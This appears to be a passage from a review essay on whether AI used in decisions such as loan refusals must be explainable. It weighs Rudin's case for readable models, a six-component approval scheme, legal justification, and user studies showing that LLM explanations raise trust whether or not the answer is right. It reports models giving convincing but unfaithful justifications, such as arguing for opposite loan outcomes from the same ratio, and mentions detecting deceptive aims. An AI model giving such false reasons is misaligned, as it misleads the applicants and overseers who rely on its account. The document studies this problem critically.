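In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead, which would remove the need for most of these tests. She reasoned that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model in every case would be a readable model that could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate,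 writing that simple models often do as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts. She proposed that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists.

COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a well-known case that supports her. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which it predicted no better than a simple model with two features. Górski reports that banks already tend to prefer simpler lending models that are accurate enough.

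The argument applies only partly to language models. A scorecard cannot process a covering letter, and no readable model can draft, translate or answer open-ended questions, so Rudin's rule would not stop anyone from using a language model for these tasks. But the bank does not need a language model to decide on loans. It can use the model only to copy figures and leave the lending rules to ordinary software. This design guarantees a true reason for each refusal. If the bank also wanted the assistant to make the recommendation, Rudin's rule would require it to show that the assistant did better than a scorecard on the same applicants.

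The bank might object that a scorecard ignores useful facts in the letter, such as a debt that ends next month. The bank could add a field for that. EU law also limits what the bank can use from the letter. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which Górski quotes, requires lenders to assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The applicant's English seems unlikely to qualify.

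### Approving a use instead of a mechanism

Konrad and colleagues think a regulator should approve a specific use by a named organisation, based on six components, without asking for the system's mechanism. They accept that evidence from inside a model is useful, but call it the "open-box fallacy" to make such evidence the decisive condition for deployment. The table applies the six components to the loan assistant and gives the paper's ratings for American credit regulation.

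| Component | Question | Example for the loan assistant | Rating for credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls within the approved purpose? | Officers use it for consumer loans, not mortgages | High |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | Officers compare recommendations with the lending policy | Medium |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone notice failures and drift after release? | The bank reruns test applications every month | Low |
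| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | One executive answers for the assistant | High |
| Contestability | Can affected people obtain reasons and appeal? | Refused applicants can ask for a review | High |
| Revocation readiness | Are there set triggers for withdrawing it? | The bank stops using it if errors pass a set level | Medium |

Each component *v* scores 1 if it is present and properly documented and 0 if it is not. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

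VC = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*₆)

A single zero therefore prevents approval. If the scores were averaged, a bank could make up for having no appeals process by monitoring the assistant very well. The rule is also demanding. Konrad and colleagues rate five areas of regulation (medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice), and each has at least one rating of Low. If Low counts as zero, the scheme would block AI in all five until someone improved the weakest component.

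The scheme still requires explanations, because contestability includes obtaining reasons, and an assistant that could give none would fail on that component alone. The suggested evidence for contestability is a documented appeals process, with figures on response times and outcomes. A bank could supply all of this while sending applicants prompt, well-written but false reasons. To protect applicants, the contestability component would need its own test of faithfulness. The High rating for credit is based on Regulation B's requirement for specific reasons. As the paper notes, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since withdrawn its 2022 circular applying that requirement to complex algorithms, although the regulation itself still applies.

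New York City's rules on hiring software show what can go wrong when candidates aren't given individual reasons. Employers must have a recent bias audit of the software, publish a summary and notify candidates. According to Konrad and colleagues, such an audit can reveal differences between groups and still leave a rejected candidate with no meaningful way to challenge the result.

Their main analogy is with surgeons: "Authorizing a surgeon to practice does not require a theory of her cognition." Examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability for malpractice and the power to withdraw a licence serve instead. On this view, regulators who insist on understanding how an AI system works internally hold it to a standard they have never applied to people.

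The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but an assistant differs from a surgeon in ways that make outside checks weaker:

- A surgeon who passes an examination can probably handle similar operations. Konrad and colleagues themselves stress that a model can do well on one task and badly on its neighbour. Narrowing the approved use helps, but letters in halting English would fall within any sensible approval for consumer loans.
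- A surgeon's blind spot affects that surgeon's patients. Several banks could use the same model, and its blind spot would then affect applicants at all of them.
- Failed operations usually become visible. An applicant who would have repaid but never got the loan leaves no failure to count.

Rerunning an assistant is also far cheaper than retesting a person, so a regulator can reasonably ask more of it.

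Konrad and colleagues concede that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that such evidence is necessary where no other signal is reliable. They still reject requiring this evidence as a universal condition of release, partly because Basu and colleagues reported a 53-point gap between what a model represents and what it does.

### Reasons that justify and reasons people can act on

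Górski would give the applicant a justification of the decision instead of an account of how the system reached it. Philosophers of science distinguish the *context of discovery*, meaning how someone arrived at a conclusion, from the *context of justification*, meaning the reasons that support it. Readers expect a judgment to set out the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them, not what happened in the judge's brain. A Polish court may follow an expert's opinion, but it cannot justify its judgment merely by stating that the expert had decided. Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a decision merely by pointing to its scoring system either.

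Górski argues that technical explanations alone do not help consumers, and asks for legal justification as well. In earlier research that the paper cites, lawyers who saw text with the influential passages highlighted were unsure how to interpret it. A justification for the loan refusal would give the debt payments of 1,350, the income of 3,000, the 40% limit and the clause of the lending policy that sets this limit. The applicant could check every item and dispute any that was wrong.

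Having to write a justification restrains a decision-maker only if wrong decisions are hard to justify. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 justified opposite recommendations from the same debt-to-income ratio. Requiring a justification does not restrain a model that can argue convincingly for either result. Even a firm 40% limit on that ratio would not solve the problem if officers sometimes made exceptions. The assistant might recommend exceptions mainly for applicants with fluent letters, and every refusal would still have a good justification. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, supported by logical rules that capture experts' knowledge, but acknowledges that the models may invent facts.

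Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations to be *actionable*, meaning that they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They hold that explanations must also be faithful, since "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", but they argue that a faithful explanation can still be useless. A chart scoring each of the letter's 200 words might be accurate and still leave the applicant with no idea what to do.

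Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that language models translate faithful technical results into plain language, with a check that the translation has not dropped or invented a cause. They also propose that models supply arguments and leave decisions to people. A medical model, for example, could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. Faithfulness matters less in that role, because an argument that someone's debts exceed a limit is sound or unsound whatever led the model to write it. The person deciding would still depend on the model's choice of which arguments to present. Herrewijnen and colleagues report no experiment of their own, so their proposal needs evidence about how people respond to such arguments.

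### What explanations do to their readers

An explanation could help a loan officer notice a bad recommendation or make that recommendation more convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) registered their hypotheses in advance and tested this with 320 people. Participants judged whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. All saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

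The explanations did not significantly change how often people were right, but they made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Participants learned the correct answer after every choice, so they had more chance to discover the AI's weaknesses than most loan officers would.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, chosen so that participants could follow them but not easily solve them. The problems came with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Each participant judged eight answers and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

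| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't support this, because people who saw the traces accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation. The result for two-sided arguments is more promising, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is well within the margin of error of about 14 points.

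Participants were also asked whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, and they said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the traces. But the traces came from the model that had answered, while a different model wrote the arguments afterwards, knowing only the question and the answer. Whether readers say an explanation helped them understand would therefore be a poor condition for release.

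Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people to rate their trust in AI answers from 1 to 7. Every answer came with an explanation written by a model, which defended wrong answers in the same format as right ones. When people based their trust on the explanation, the average rating was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The experiment shows that people struggled to tell good explanations from bad ones, though the researchers had filtered out the explanations that looked least trustworthy. It doesn't show whether people would have done better without explanations, because nobody was tested that way.

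People are open to persuasion even on everyday matters. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. Compared with ratings from an earlier study without arguments, an argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by 0.45 to 0.47 points, but an argument for a right answer lowered its rating by 0.26 to 0.44. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it.

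Right answers still scored higher on average, but the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from almost two points to about one. Showing arguments on both sides did not restore the gap, which was 0.97 points on one set of questions and 1.46 on the other. This is a reason for caution about the two-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues and Herrewijnen and colleagues favour.

The most favorable result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw an AI's answer with its explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw the answer alone. Those who saw explanations also overcame 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for the other group. The reported statistics imply fewer than 100 participants on this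 task, but the difference is large.

Explanations may work well for LSAT questions because everything needed to judge the argument is on the page. A reader can follow an explanation step by step and notice where it fails. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, a student's record did not show whether the student had passed, so a reader could judge only whether the explanation sounded right. This account is plausible but untested, since the experiments also differ in other ways.

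A bank officer checking an AI assistant's answer may benefit more from evidence than from an explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers that an AI had drawn from documents. They worked faster with relevant passages than with the full document, at comparable quality. They also worked quickly with an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate. The bank could therefore first show the officer the line of the bank statement with the 1,350 and the clause with the 40% limit, and show the assistant's explanation later.

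All these participants were in the officer's position, deciding whether to accept an AI's answer. A convincing false reason might discourage a refused applicant from making an appeal that would have succeeded, but these experiments do not measure how often that would happen.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement comes from people thinking of different systems. Some outputs can be checked without knowing how the model produced them. If proof-checking software accepts a model's mathematical proof, the proof is correct whatever led the model to write it. Requiring an explanation there would add work without adding safety, and the argument for outside checks is at its strongest. A loan refusal is harder to check. An officer can compare it with the policy, but where the policy leaves room for judgement, the comparison does little to show whether the refusal was right. How the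 assistant reached its recommendation is then part of the evidence on whether the recommendation was good.

People can also be owed reasons regardless of a system's accuracy. Even if a test showed that the bank's assistant never made a mistake, Regulation B would still entitle an American applicant to the real reasons for a refusal. Similarly, in Konrad and colleagues' scheme, good monitoring cannot make up for a missing appeals process. People have no comparable right to know why a model translated a sentence one way or recommended a particular film, but a rule covering every release would treat these cases like the bank's refusal.

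The remaining difference is how much harm a hidden cause could do before anyone found it. The bank can test the influences it suspects, monitor its refusals and reverse a bad one. *Require AGI to be Explainable* is concerned with systems capable of irreversible damage, for which monitoring after release may come too late. Evidence about why such a system behaves well would matter much more than it does for loans. But changing the input works worst for questions about a system's aims, and the tools that read activations still produce false claims. If a regulator required a verified explanation of those aims, no current method could show that a system had met the requirement, which would then come close to the ban on AI progress that the paper warns about.
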